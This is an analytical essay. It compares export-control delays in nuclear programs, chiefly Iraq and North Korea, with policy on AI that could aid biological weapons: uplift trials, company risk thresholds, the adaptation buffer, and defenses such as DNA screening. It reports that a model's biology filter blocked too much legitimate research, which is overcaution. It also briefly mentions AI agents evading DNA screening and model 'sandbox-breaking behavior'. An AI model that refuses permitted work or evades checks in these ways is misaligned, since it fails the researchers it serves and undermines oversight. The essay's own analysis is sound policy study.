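In 1976 Iraq bought a 40-megawatt research reactor, Osirak, from France. Israel bombed it in June 1981, shortly before it was due to start operating. Iraq then decided to enrich uranium in secret, according to *Iraq’s Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright 1997), a history by one of the later inspectors. Its scientists rejected centrifuges as too difficult and chose machines like the old American calutrons, partly because the main equipment was not on any international control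 list.

Historians disagree about whether bombing the Osirak reactor bought time. A simple bomb needs about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Iraqi scientists had estimated that the reactor could make at most 2 kilograms a year, enough for one bomb every three years. Israeli estimates were about four times as high, enough for slightly more than one bomb a year. The political scientist Dan Reiter doubts that the attack caused a substantial delay, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* finds that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower technical route but also led it to start a secret weapons program.

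Iraq created many of the later obstacles itself. Saddam Hussein had two senior scientists arrested in 1979 and 1980, and his war with Iran drained the country's resources, according to the Arms Control Association. He also barred the weapons program from seeking foreign help. Braut-Hegghammer describes scientists spending days in meetings blaming one another for delays. Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, ignored the ban after he took charge, and German experts helped Iraq make steady progress on centrifuges between 1988 and 1990. Suppliers' refusals caused some of the earlier delay, but Saddam's ban makes their share hard to estimate.

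Iraq's 1988 plan called for a first weapon by the summer of 1991. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, its main enrichment plant was at least a year behind schedule. Albright reports that the plant could not have made its first 15 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium before 1992, and the centrifuge plant was a few years from making useful amounts.

After invading Kuwait, Saddam's government ordered a crash program to build one bomb within six months. It planned to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel that Iraq had bought legally and that the IAEA was inspecting. Export controls could not help because the material was already in the country. The work was several months behind when allied bombing stopped it in January 1991. Inspectors later judged that Iraq could have finished a device by the middle or end of that year if it had solved certain technical problems, but the device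 would have been too large for its existing missiles.

Iraq was therefore perhaps a year from a single crude bomb, and further from a steady supply of them. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would most likely have acquired nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. The Office of Technology Assessment had suggested that without export controls, Iraq might have had a bomb before the invasion. To do so, Iraq would have had to beat its own 1988 schedule by about a year. That is possible, but only if controls had already delayed the program considerably.

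The discovery came after the American-led war to free Kuwait. A UN resolution of April 1991 required Iraq to declare its nuclear material and gave inspectors unusual powers. Iraq at first declared only what it had already reported to the IAEA. In the summer of 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment out of the back of a military camp, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. That autumn inspectors obtained documents proving that Iraq had been developing nuclear weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists' *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* recounts. The IAEA learned about the crash program only in August 1995, after Kamel defected.

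The inspectors removed the reactor fuel and destroyed more than 50,000 square meters of buildings. They found no sign that Iraq itself had produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material. They had the access to discover the program and act on it only because Iraq had been defeated in war.

The discovery also led suppliers to tighten their rules in 1992. It is hard to tell how much this slowed later programs. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015), a dissertation on bargaining with nuclear technology, notes that Japan opened its first centrifuge plant in eight years with foreign assistance, while Iran took 17 years under tighter restrictions. But Iran started before the 1992 rules, and it had less industry than Japan and a poor centrifuge design from the Khan network.

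### North Korea: eight years of frozen plutonium

Suppliers had little to withhold from North Korea. Soviet institutes had trained several hundred of its specialists, and by the 1970s they could run a program without outside help. The country chose natural-uranium, graphite reactors based on a British design whose specifications were public. Hecker (2010), in *Lessons Learned from the North Korean Nuclear Crises*, explains that enrichment was beyond North Korea's reach and that foreign help with a heavy-water reactor would have been hard to get after India's 1974 test. Denial thus left North Korea with a type of reactor that it could build alone and that was well suited to making weapons-grade plutonium.

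North Korea's first plutonium-production reactor, at Yongbyon, started up in 1986 and could make about one bomb's worth a year. A reprocessing plant followed, and two much larger reactors were under construction. North Korea had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union would not otherwise consider selling it power reactors, but it kept inspectors out of the new plants until 1992. The inspectors soon found that their measurements did not match North Korea's declaration. In 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel containing an estimated 20 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, and came close to war with the United States before former President Jimmy Carter brokered a freeze.

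The delay in this case came from a negotiated deal rather than export controls. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea stopped running its reactor and reprocessing plant and halted work on the larger reactors. In return, the United States and its allies promised two power reactors less suited to weapons, by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tons of heavy oil a year until the first one was ready. Both governments also promised to move toward normal relations.

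The freeze lasted about eight years. When it ended, North Korea took less than four years to reprocess the stored fuel and test a bomb, in October 2006. Had it moved at the same pace from 1994, it would have tested in about 1998, so the freeze probably delayed the test by roughly as long as it lasted. The freeze may not have delayed the first weapon as much, because the CIA thought in the early 1990s that North Korea might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

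The effect on the size of the arsenal was probably greater. Hecker estimated in 2010 that North Korea had enough plutonium for four to eight weapons but could have had a hundred or more without restraint. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* reports that Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, thought it could have had as many as 100 by 2003. Both figures depend on the larger, unfinished reactors, which North Korea might have struggled to complete during the economic collapse and natural disasters of the 1990s. The small reactor would have made enough plutonium for only about eight bombs in eight years, and the fuel unloaded in 1994 contained enough for another three to five.

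The United States and its partners used the time badly. Many members of Congress thought the agreement rewarded bad behavior, and Congress failed to fund important parts of it. The annual cost of the oil rose from about $30 million to over $100 million. In June 2002 the Congressional Research Service (2002) described progress as very slow, and by that November it expected the power reactors to be completed well after 2010. North Korea had seen better political relations as the most important part of the deal, while Washington treated it mainly as a limit on weapons. The two governments came closest to a settlement in October 2000, when they declared that neither had hostile intent toward the other, but the incoming Bush administration opposed the agreement.

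North Korea used the same years to look for another route to a bomb, through uranium enrichment. It bought centrifuge technology from the Khan network in the late 1990s and enrichment materials elsewhere, which Hecker considers a violation of the agreement. American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002. The United States and its allies suspended the oil shipments on 14 November, and North Korea responded by expelling the inspectors and resuming reprocessing, as *Did North Korea Cheat* describes.

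Letting the freeze collapse was probably the most damaging mistake. An American intelligence estimate that November put the enrichment plant at least three years from operation, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*, while North Korea needed only months to extract the plutonium from its stored fuel. By 2004 American officials thought North Korea had probably reprocessed most or all of the 8,000 fuel rods and might have made four to six bombs from them, the Congressional Research Service (2005) reported. Washington had time to negotiate over enrichment while keeping the plutonium frozen, though it could not ignore the enrichment work, since a finished plant might have supplied two or more weapons a year.

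The agreement made this mistake possible by leaving the fuel rods in a cooling pool in North Korea, to be removed later. With the rods still there, North Korea could reverse the freeze quickly. Libya's bargain was harder to undo because American planes carried away the most sensitive equipment within weeks.

Both governments therefore share the blame, though North Korea may never have intended to give up every route to a bomb. Hecker thinks its leaders seriously explored better relations with the United States in the early 1990s, and slowed their program only when they believed relations were improving. By 2010 he thought no offer would persuade them to give up the weapons. If he is right on both points, a settlement was most likely during the years of the freeze.

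### When a pause is leverage

Volpe argues that a government that can make fissile material but builds no bomb may be bargaining, even if it seems to be showing restraint. It threatens to build a weapon unless another government meets its demands, and promises not to if they are met. Japan linked its nuclear future to the return of Okinawa in the 1960s, and Pakistan offered limits on its program in exchange for American aid. A long pause can then win concessions, which gives the government a reason to keep the program going.

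The threat works only if the government could carry it out. South Korea had only contracts in 1975, and the United States could stop the program by getting them canceled. However, a program that is too advanced makes the promise hard to believe. Outsiders will demand deeper cuts and closer inspection, and by then the program employs many people who want it to continue. In both the dissertation and *Atomic Leverage* (2017), Volpe concludes that the "sweet spot" between too little capability and too much is around the point when a state first becomes able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium.

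North Korea fits this pattern in some respects. It accepted a freeze in 1994, but in 2007 it took only the first steps of a plan to disable its plutonium plants. Iran accepted a proposal in 2009 to send much of its enriched uranium abroad, then backed out. But North Korea was already past the early stages in 1994, when its unloaded fuel contained enough plutonium for several bombs. Iran also agreed to strict limits in 2015, when it had thousands of centrifuges. Volpe accounts for such cases by saying that a government with an advanced program can still reassure others if it accepts large sacrifices at the start, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

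Two signs suggest that a government is using a pause as leverage: it explicitly ties the future of its program to a demand, and it speeds up or slows down technical work to suit the negotiations. Volpe does not count Argentina and Brazil as cases of leverage because they made no such threats, or Iraq because it wanted a weapon more than concessions. A government using its program as leverage may resume work when concessions stop, as North Korea did, whereas one that paused for its own reasons should hold back even without them.

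If programs become harder to give up as they mature, a delay is worth more early than late. Suppose a program needs seven years to learn to make fissile material, with an 8 percent chance of ending each year, and another three to build a weapon, with a 2 percent chance each year. Its chance of ending without a weapon is 47 percent. Five extra years in the early stage would raise that chance to 65 percent, but five in the late stage only to 53 percent. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate why diplomats should make an offer before a program can produce fissile material, even though the threat seems less urgent then.

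### The countries compared

The years in the table are mostly upper limits or rough estimates, and several countries followed more than one route.

| Country | What suppliers withheld | Years gained, as far as known | What ended or continued the program | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | French reprocessing plant, Canadian research reactor | Unknown; the program stopped before the earliest forecast date for a bomb | American pressure and the loss of the French plant ended it in 1976 | Discovery and action, then a bargain over protection |
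| Taiwan | West German reprocessing plant | Probably several, but less than a decade | American pressure ended it in 1988 | Hedging, then discovery and action |
| Argentina | Reactor fuel, and some sales without full inspections | Unknown; no firm decision to build a bomb | Settlement with Brazil and full inspections | Change of government, then a bargain |
| Brazil | German enrichment and reprocessing technology | Some delay to enrichment, much less than 12 years | Settlement with Argentina and full inspections | Change of government, then a bargain |
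| South Africa | Enrichment technology and reactor fuel | Perhaps up to two before the first device | Built six weapons, then dismantled them | Change of threat and government, after the arsenal existed |
| Libya | Reactors, enrichment equipment and probably a conversion plant | Up to six from the UN embargo; otherwise unknown | Gave up the program in 2003 | Bargain, helped by discovery |
| India | Reactor fuel, heavy water and reactors after 1974 | None before the first test; at most a few afterward | Continued, with further tests in 1998 | Wasted: home production, then rival interests |
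| Pakistan | French reprocessing plant and some centrifuge parts | Probably under three from losing the plant; up to two from controls on parts | Continued, with enough uranium for a bomb by 1983 | Wasted: a rival interest and home production |
| Iraq | Some dual-use equipment | Unknown | War and inspections stopped it in 1991 | Discovery and action, after a war |
| North Korea | Little that its plutonium program needed | About eight from the freeze, which was not export denial | Continued, with a test in 2006 | Wasted: a failed bargain and another supplier |

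## AI-enabled biological capability: delay it or stop it from spreading?

In a newer debate about artificial intelligence (AI), the main purpose of delay is to allow time for preparation, which mattered least in the nuclear cases. AI models such as Claude and ChatGPT can answer expert questions in biology, and some researchers fear they will help people who previously couldn't make biological weapons to do so. The Office of Technology Assessment expected little from export controls on biological weapons because the equipment is so common. That leaves skill as one of the main obstacles, and AI might make that obstacle easier to overcome.

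A government building a bomb may change its mind while export controls delay it. The spread of an AI capability is unlikely to end in a similar way, because nobody can recall an AI model that people have already downloaded, and some of those who might misuse it will never lose interest. In the model from the second section, the annual chance that the spread ends is therefore close to zero. Delay can then help only by allowing defenses to be ready in time or by reducing the number of years of danger.

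### How much AI helps

Researchers call the amount an AI system improves a person's performance on a task "uplift". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modeled the laboratory side of producing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

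Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to be meaningful, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent to succeed without AI and 40 percent with it. At the success rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36 percent of the time, and a tripling 73 percent of the time.

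They then pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The pooled analysis is weaker evidence because the researchers chose it after seeing the results, but it suggests a modest benefit more than none. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Montgomery's point about tacit knowledge in centrifuge programs.

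The trial may overstate what a novice could do alone, since it supplied an equipped laboratory and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. It may also understate what AI can do now, because participants had four hours of training in using the models and those models are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, rates its newer models as more capable of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains the two thresholds it uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of either kind, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Three weeks later, the *System Card*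 (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated that model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and Opus 5.5 shared several weaknesses that had led to that judgment.

The CB-1 rating is consistent with the trial. Models improved in the year between the two, and a company choosing safeguards has good reason to assume that a model is dangerous before anyone has proved it, though that assumption does not measure how many novices would succeed.

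For the next model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic ran an exercise with teams of experts. Graders thought that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. However, no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how new its ideas were. Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that nobody outside the company can tell what score would have changed the verdict. All these ratings are a company's assessments of its own products. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also records a change to the threshold for novel weapons, which makes verdicts from different dates harder to compare.

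Trained scientists are also a concern. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). That wording does not establish what the scientists intended. Trained people can recognize a wrong answer and ask a better question, so they may gain more from AI than the volunteers in the trial did.

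### The case for stopping the spread

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that if capable AI "virologists" spread widely, rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe. They want states to keep such capabilities away from rogue actors altogether. They treat rivalry between states as a separate problem, to be managed by the threat of sabotage.

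Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, opposes this approach. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, identifies three parts of the plan:

- **Chips:** governments track where advanced AI chips are, to restrict their spread.
- **Model weights:** developers guard the weights, the numbers that hold what a model has learned, so that nobody can copy a dangerous one.
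- **Safeguards:** developers build in technical measures that make a model less likely to help with an attack.

A group that wants a dangerous capability can train its own model, obtain somebody else's, or use one through a company's service, and each of the plan's measures obstructs one of these routes. The plan also requires that nobody release a dangerous model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and alter. A company can cut off a customer of its own service, as Anthropic did, but not someone running a downloaded copy.

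The case for prevention rests on the scale of the harm. If one attack could kill millions, delaying the capability only postpones the danger. Gheorghe found that nuclear suppliers could close a market when they were few and acted together. This lends prevention some support, because for now only a few companies, using scarce chips, can build the most advanced AI models.

### Why Toner expects lasting denial to fail

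Toner accepts that the danger is real and that society is not ready for it, but she objects on grounds of cost. Each year's most advanced model costs more to train than the last, while the cost of matching a given level of ability falls quickly once a model has reached it. She observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a good gaming computer a couple of years later. Chip controls can therefore limit who builds the most advanced models, but they are useless against someone who wants a fixed capability that a handful of chips can provide.

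An invented example shows what falling costs do to a control. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to reproduce when it first appears, and the cost halves every six months. After five years it is about $100,000, and after ten years less than $100. Now suppose a control makes the capability ten times as expensive for a rogue group. The group has to wait until the cost has fallen tenfold, which takes about 20 months. If the cost halves every H months and the control multiplies it by m, the delay is:

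**H × log₂(m)**

A control that raised the cost a hundredfold would add 40 months instead of 20. To keep the capability out of reach for as long as it remained dangerous, the obstacle would have to grow as fast as the cost fell.

Toner makes the same point by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors would at first watch enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective every year. She adds that nuclear technology has not developed this way. Kemp's history of the centrifuge suggests that it has, but only to a limited extent and over decades.

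She proposes instead to use what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time between when a dangerous AI capability is foreseen and when it becomes widely available. She is open to all three of Hendrycks's measures if they are meant to lengthen that time, and she finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. But she reads Hendrycks and his colleagues as intending to deny access indefinitely. Much of the wider dispute therefore resembles the one over nuclear exports, where people described the same controls as either delay or prevention.

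Permanent denial looks unrealistic because costs are falling, but society may not adapt in time. Toner concedes that the buffer could be too short, that several new threats could arrive at once, or that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation more dangerous. In any of these cases, a strict regime that held for even a few extra years would have been valuable. It would also be a mistake, however, to rely on the controls and neglect defenses.

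### What restriction costs defenders

Researchers who develop vaccines and treatments also use AI, and a filter cannot easily distinguish their questions from an attacker's. Constantin reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests the model blocked by about 85 percent because the filter was stopping too much legitimate work. Anthropic continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology, which vaccine researchers also need. The November release, Fable 5.2, blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the newer safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic claims, the earlier filter hindered researchers without providing any extra safety.

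Neither percentage measures how much defensive research the filters delayed. When Fable blocks a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers it, so the researcher gets weaker help instead of none. Even so, the new version blocks most biology research tasks.

The trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to think that restricting AI for everyone could do substantial harm to legitimate research. If experts gain more from AI than novices do, such a restriction would hinder a vaccine laboratory more than an untrained attacker. It would also hinder trained attackers, whom a developer would most want to stop, more than untrained ones. India's nuclear program is a warning, because the cutoffs after 1974 hurt its power stations more than its weapons work.

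Toner suggests that defenders can use the most advanced models to prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do with weaker ones. This works only if defenders have access to the advanced models before then. Many other preparations, such as stockpiling protective equipment, don't require AI, so restricting defenders' access would slow only part of the work.

### How long the buffer lasts

The buffer begins when experts can clearly foresee a capability, which may be well before any model has it. Suppose developers can see in January 2027 that their models will soon have some dangerous ability. A closed model, which people can use only through its developer, reaches that level in January 2028, and an open-weight model matches it six months later. The lag between the closed and open models is 6 months, but the buffer is 18. In general:

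**Buffer = warning before the first capable model + lag until wide availability**

When Toner wrote her essay, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known biological weapons, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving such help. The buffer has probably also begun for AI that helps make novel weapons, since companies now test for that ability, but Anthropic has not yet judged that any of its models has it.

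Only the second part of the buffer is measured regularly. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of capability, and in May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for particular fields, which show longer lags. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports a related estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared American and Chinese models.

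| Comparison | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed models, general capability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, spatial reasoning | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cyber capability | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese and American models | November 2026 | 6–12 months |

None of these figures measures the lag in biology, which could be longer or shorter. It could be longer because developers of open-weight models may put less effort into biology than into coding, or leave hazardous material out of their training data. It could be shorter because a specialized biology model might match a much larger general one in its own field. The trial also showed that test scores are an uncertain guide to what people can do in a laboratory. And an open-weight model becomes dangerous once it crosses the relevant capability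 threshold, even if it still trails the best closed model.

If lags of four to seven months applied to biology, an open-weight model comparable to Opus 5.5 would appear between January and April 2027. A less capable model might already be able to help a novice with a known weapon, so the buffer for that threat may be nearly or already over.

### What could lengthen it

Staged access gives vetted users a capability before the public gets it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers Fable to everyone, while organizations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which is the same model with different safeguards. Of the three methods considered here, this one harms defenders least, although small laboratories may find the vetting harder to pass. A single company can extend the buffer this way only until a competitor offers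 the same capability without restrictions, and the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, according to Amodei.

Delaying the release of weights could add more time. If developers of open-weight models waited an extra year before publishing, a four-month lag would grow to sixteen months. Toner values the existing friction, in which companies keep their best models private and open equivalents follow months or years later. But the existing lag is only indirect evidence that a deliberate delay would work, since some of it is the time other developers need to catch up. A deliberate delay would also need every capable developer to take part, as a cartel of nuclear suppliers needs every supplier.

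Theft of a model's weights could end a delay immediately. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to protect its model weights better, and Mathur reports that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. That count doesn't measure how well the company could now resist a determined government. The postponement may also lengthen the buffer by making the next advance arrive later, provided no competitor makes that advance first.

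Limits on hazardous training data would keep the most dangerous biological material out of what a model learns from, so the model would never acquire some of the knowledge that a safeguard would otherwise have to block. This approach is attractive for open-weight models because developers lose control of them on release. But the limits could make a model less useful to vaccine researchers, and a model with strong general scientific ability might still give an attacker some help. Nobody has established how many months such limits would add to the buffer, so the case for them rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

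Better forecasting would also lengthen the buffer, by starting it sooner. Toner wants companies to keep running uplift trials for this reason. But trials are slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. By then, at the pace Epoch AI has measured, open-weight models had probably matched the general capability of the models in the trial. A trial can give useful warning only if researchers run it on the most advanced models and report the results within weeks.

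## Can biological defenses be built in the time available?

The adaptation buffer is useful only if somebody builds defenses before it ends. In the cases Epoch AI has measured, open-weight models catch up with closed ones in roughly four to seven months. The buffer for AI that helps with known biological weapons may already be nearly over. Few pandemic defenses can go from proposal to wide use within months. DNA screening rules and a first reserve of respirators might take about a year, but cleaner indoor air and vaccines for everyone would take several years.

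### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, trace the harm from an AI system through five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm leads to wider damage. Filters, staged access and secure model weights act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the other three, whatever capabilities exist and whoever has them. It takes three forms:

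- Avoidance makes a dangerous use harder or riskier to attempt, by withholding something the user needs or by making punishment likely.
- Defense lowers the chance that an attempt does any initial harm.
- Remedy limits the damage that follows.

The scheme's worked examples are election manipulation, cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of control to AI decision-makers, but it also fits biology. If the first infections are the initial harm and a pandemic is the wider damage, DNA screening is avoidance, because it withholds a material the attacker needs. Air-cleaning equipment that runs all day is a defense, because it can stop people from catching a disease nobody has noticed yet. Respirators and new vaccines are mostly remedies, because few people will use them until someone has detected an outbreak. Late detection therefore delays their use.

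Strong defenses might also discourage an attack. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing attackers' confidence that a biological weapon would succeed or spread. That could deter a government or a calculating group, but probably not someone who would be satisfied with causing panic even if the attack failed.

Bernardi and colleagues think adaptation will become more important as AI gets cheaper. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. At this rate the cost halves about every seven months, close to the six months in the previous section's hypothetical example. Safeguards also get cheaper to overcome. In a January 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange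 discussed the safeguard of training open-weight models without dangerous data. Overcoming it currently takes hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but he expects it to take only thousands within two years.

To adapt, a society has to identify a risk, work out a response and carry it out on a large enough scale. The blog post *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of road deaths, which began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drunk driving all helped. But people learned to make cars safer from decades of separate accidents, and a pandemic could kill millions before anyone could learn from it.

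### DNA synthesis screening

Biologists can order synthetic DNA from companies, which can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones and checking that the customer is legitimate. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes a comparison of screening with more than 200 other places to intervene, none of which looked as promising. IFP presents screening as a way to gain time for vaccines and protective equipment, so screening is partly another form of delay.

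Governments have been slow to require it. After scientists synthesized poliovirus in 2002, private groups developed screening software for companies to use voluntarily. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe American practice since then as a series of reactive steps. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a stricter policy, 15 months after the deadline in its own executive order, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

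Once the policy takes full effect in October 2027, anyone who receives federal money for life science research will be allowed to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will verify the screening systems. Buyers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

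Privately funded laboratories are exempt. NTI wants Congress to close this gap by merging two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, early in its next term. The House bill dates from 31 August and was still in committee when PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) last listed it. In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed a letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the signatories). In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that covers screening, and health ministers first debated it the following June, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

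American rules may also affect suppliers abroad. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that companies may adopt screening even without a treaty, to keep access to the American market. IFP spoke to a German supplier that had already bought better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

IFP wants more than 80 percent of suppliers worldwide to screen both orders and customers by 2030. In its model, screening by a few companies achieves almost nothing, because an attacker can easily buy from another. The benefit rises quickly only when more than 50 to 60 percent of suppliers screen. About 69 percent of the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA are in the United States, China and the European Union. Laws in all three would therefore miss the target unless enough companies elsewhere screened voluntarily.

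The model also requires that attackers cannot tell which companies screen, so IFP warns against publishing a list of those that do. The new American policy may make this hard to keep secret, because grant recipients will need to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker could use the same information to look for one that isn't.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. It also cites a British estimate that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. That works out to a cost of about £60 million a year.

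Technology could weaken the screening of DNA orders before screening becomes universal. Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, a post from the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, report that scientists can now assemble genomes from short pieces of DNA, so screening only gene-length orders is not enough. They also think AI agents could get around many current screening methods unless developers improve those methods. They are working on both problems, but are prepared to give screening a lower priority if it proves less robust than they hoped.

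### Early detection

Most disease tests look for a particular pathogen and can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, so it can also detect unfamiliar viruses. The blogger oliviahelens, who works on biosecurity policy at IFP, helped write a proposal for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to spend $80 million a year on a warning system. The agency would add metagenomic sequencing to its existing surveillance of travelers, wastewater and patients. The proposal has no completion date. Some sites could probably start within months because they already collect samples, but national coverage would take longer.

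Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to set legal requirements for how much of the country the monitoring covers and how quickly it detects a threat. They also recommend a trust fund, so that the money does not depend on each year's budget.

A detection system can still go wrong after the government has paid for the equipment. BioWatch, an earlier American system, was supposed to detect the release of biological agents in cities, but naturally occurring microbes often set it off. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes how these false alarms undermined trust and complicated a rapid response. A new system will save little time if health officials hesitate to act on its warnings.

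### Respirators and cleaner indoor air

Respirators filter natural and engineered viruses equally well, and manufacturers already know how to make them, so the main task is to buy, store and distribute enough. oliviahelens and other IFP staff recommend lasting funding for respirators in the Strategic National Stockpile, the federal reserve of emergency medical supplies, but do not give a quantity or a price. A government with the money could probably build a useful reserve for health workers and other essential staff within about a year.

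Cleaning indoor air would take longer. Two candidate methods are far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that can inactivate germs in occupied rooms, and glycol vapors. Under the same proposal, the government would fund large trials and then recommend changes to the standard for controlling infectious aerosols in buildings, and Congress would help building owners buy the equipment. Most of this work has to happen in order, because the changes to the standard depend on the trial results and owners need the standard to know what to buy. Most people would probably wait several years before working or studying in treated air.

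### Vaccines and treatments

Companies delivered mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in less than nine months, which IFP attributes partly to decades of earlier investment. Low-income countries still waited more than two years for adequate coverage. A vaccine against an unfamiliar engineered virus could take longer to develop, because researchers might know much less about the virus at the start.

Governments could shorten the wait, as IFP staff have proposed, by paying factories to stay ready between emergencies and by promising in advance to buy antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Governments could also vaccinate people before an attack. Moulange told Wiblin that several vaccines, each intended to protect against a family of viruses, had reached the second or third phase of clinical trials. He suggests giving them first to armed forces and essential workers. But the trials may fail,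 and a vaccine for one family might not protect against a virus from another.

### How the defenses compare

In this table, "probably" marks an inference from the work involved, where the proposals have no date.

| Defense | Time needed | Cost | State in late 2026 | Fits a buffer of months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 11 months from the American policy to full effect; 2030 target for 80% of suppliers worldwide | $1.18 to $14.04 per customer check; about £60 million a year in the UK | American policy covers federally funded buyers only; wider laws pending | National rules nearly; global coverage no |
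| Early detection | Probably months for the first sites and years for national coverage | $80 million a year in the United States | Sampling networks exist; the expanded sequencing system is a proposal | First sites only |
| Respirators | Probably about a year for a first reserve | No price in the proposal | Stockpile exists; advocates want lasting funding | Nearly, for essential workers |
| Cleaner indoor air | Probably several years | No price in the proposal | Large trials and purchase incentives are proposals | No |
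| Vaccines and treatments | Under nine months for the first COVID-19 vaccines; over two years for adequate coverage in low-income countries | No price in the proposal | Broad vaccines in trials; standby factories and drug purchases are proposals | No |

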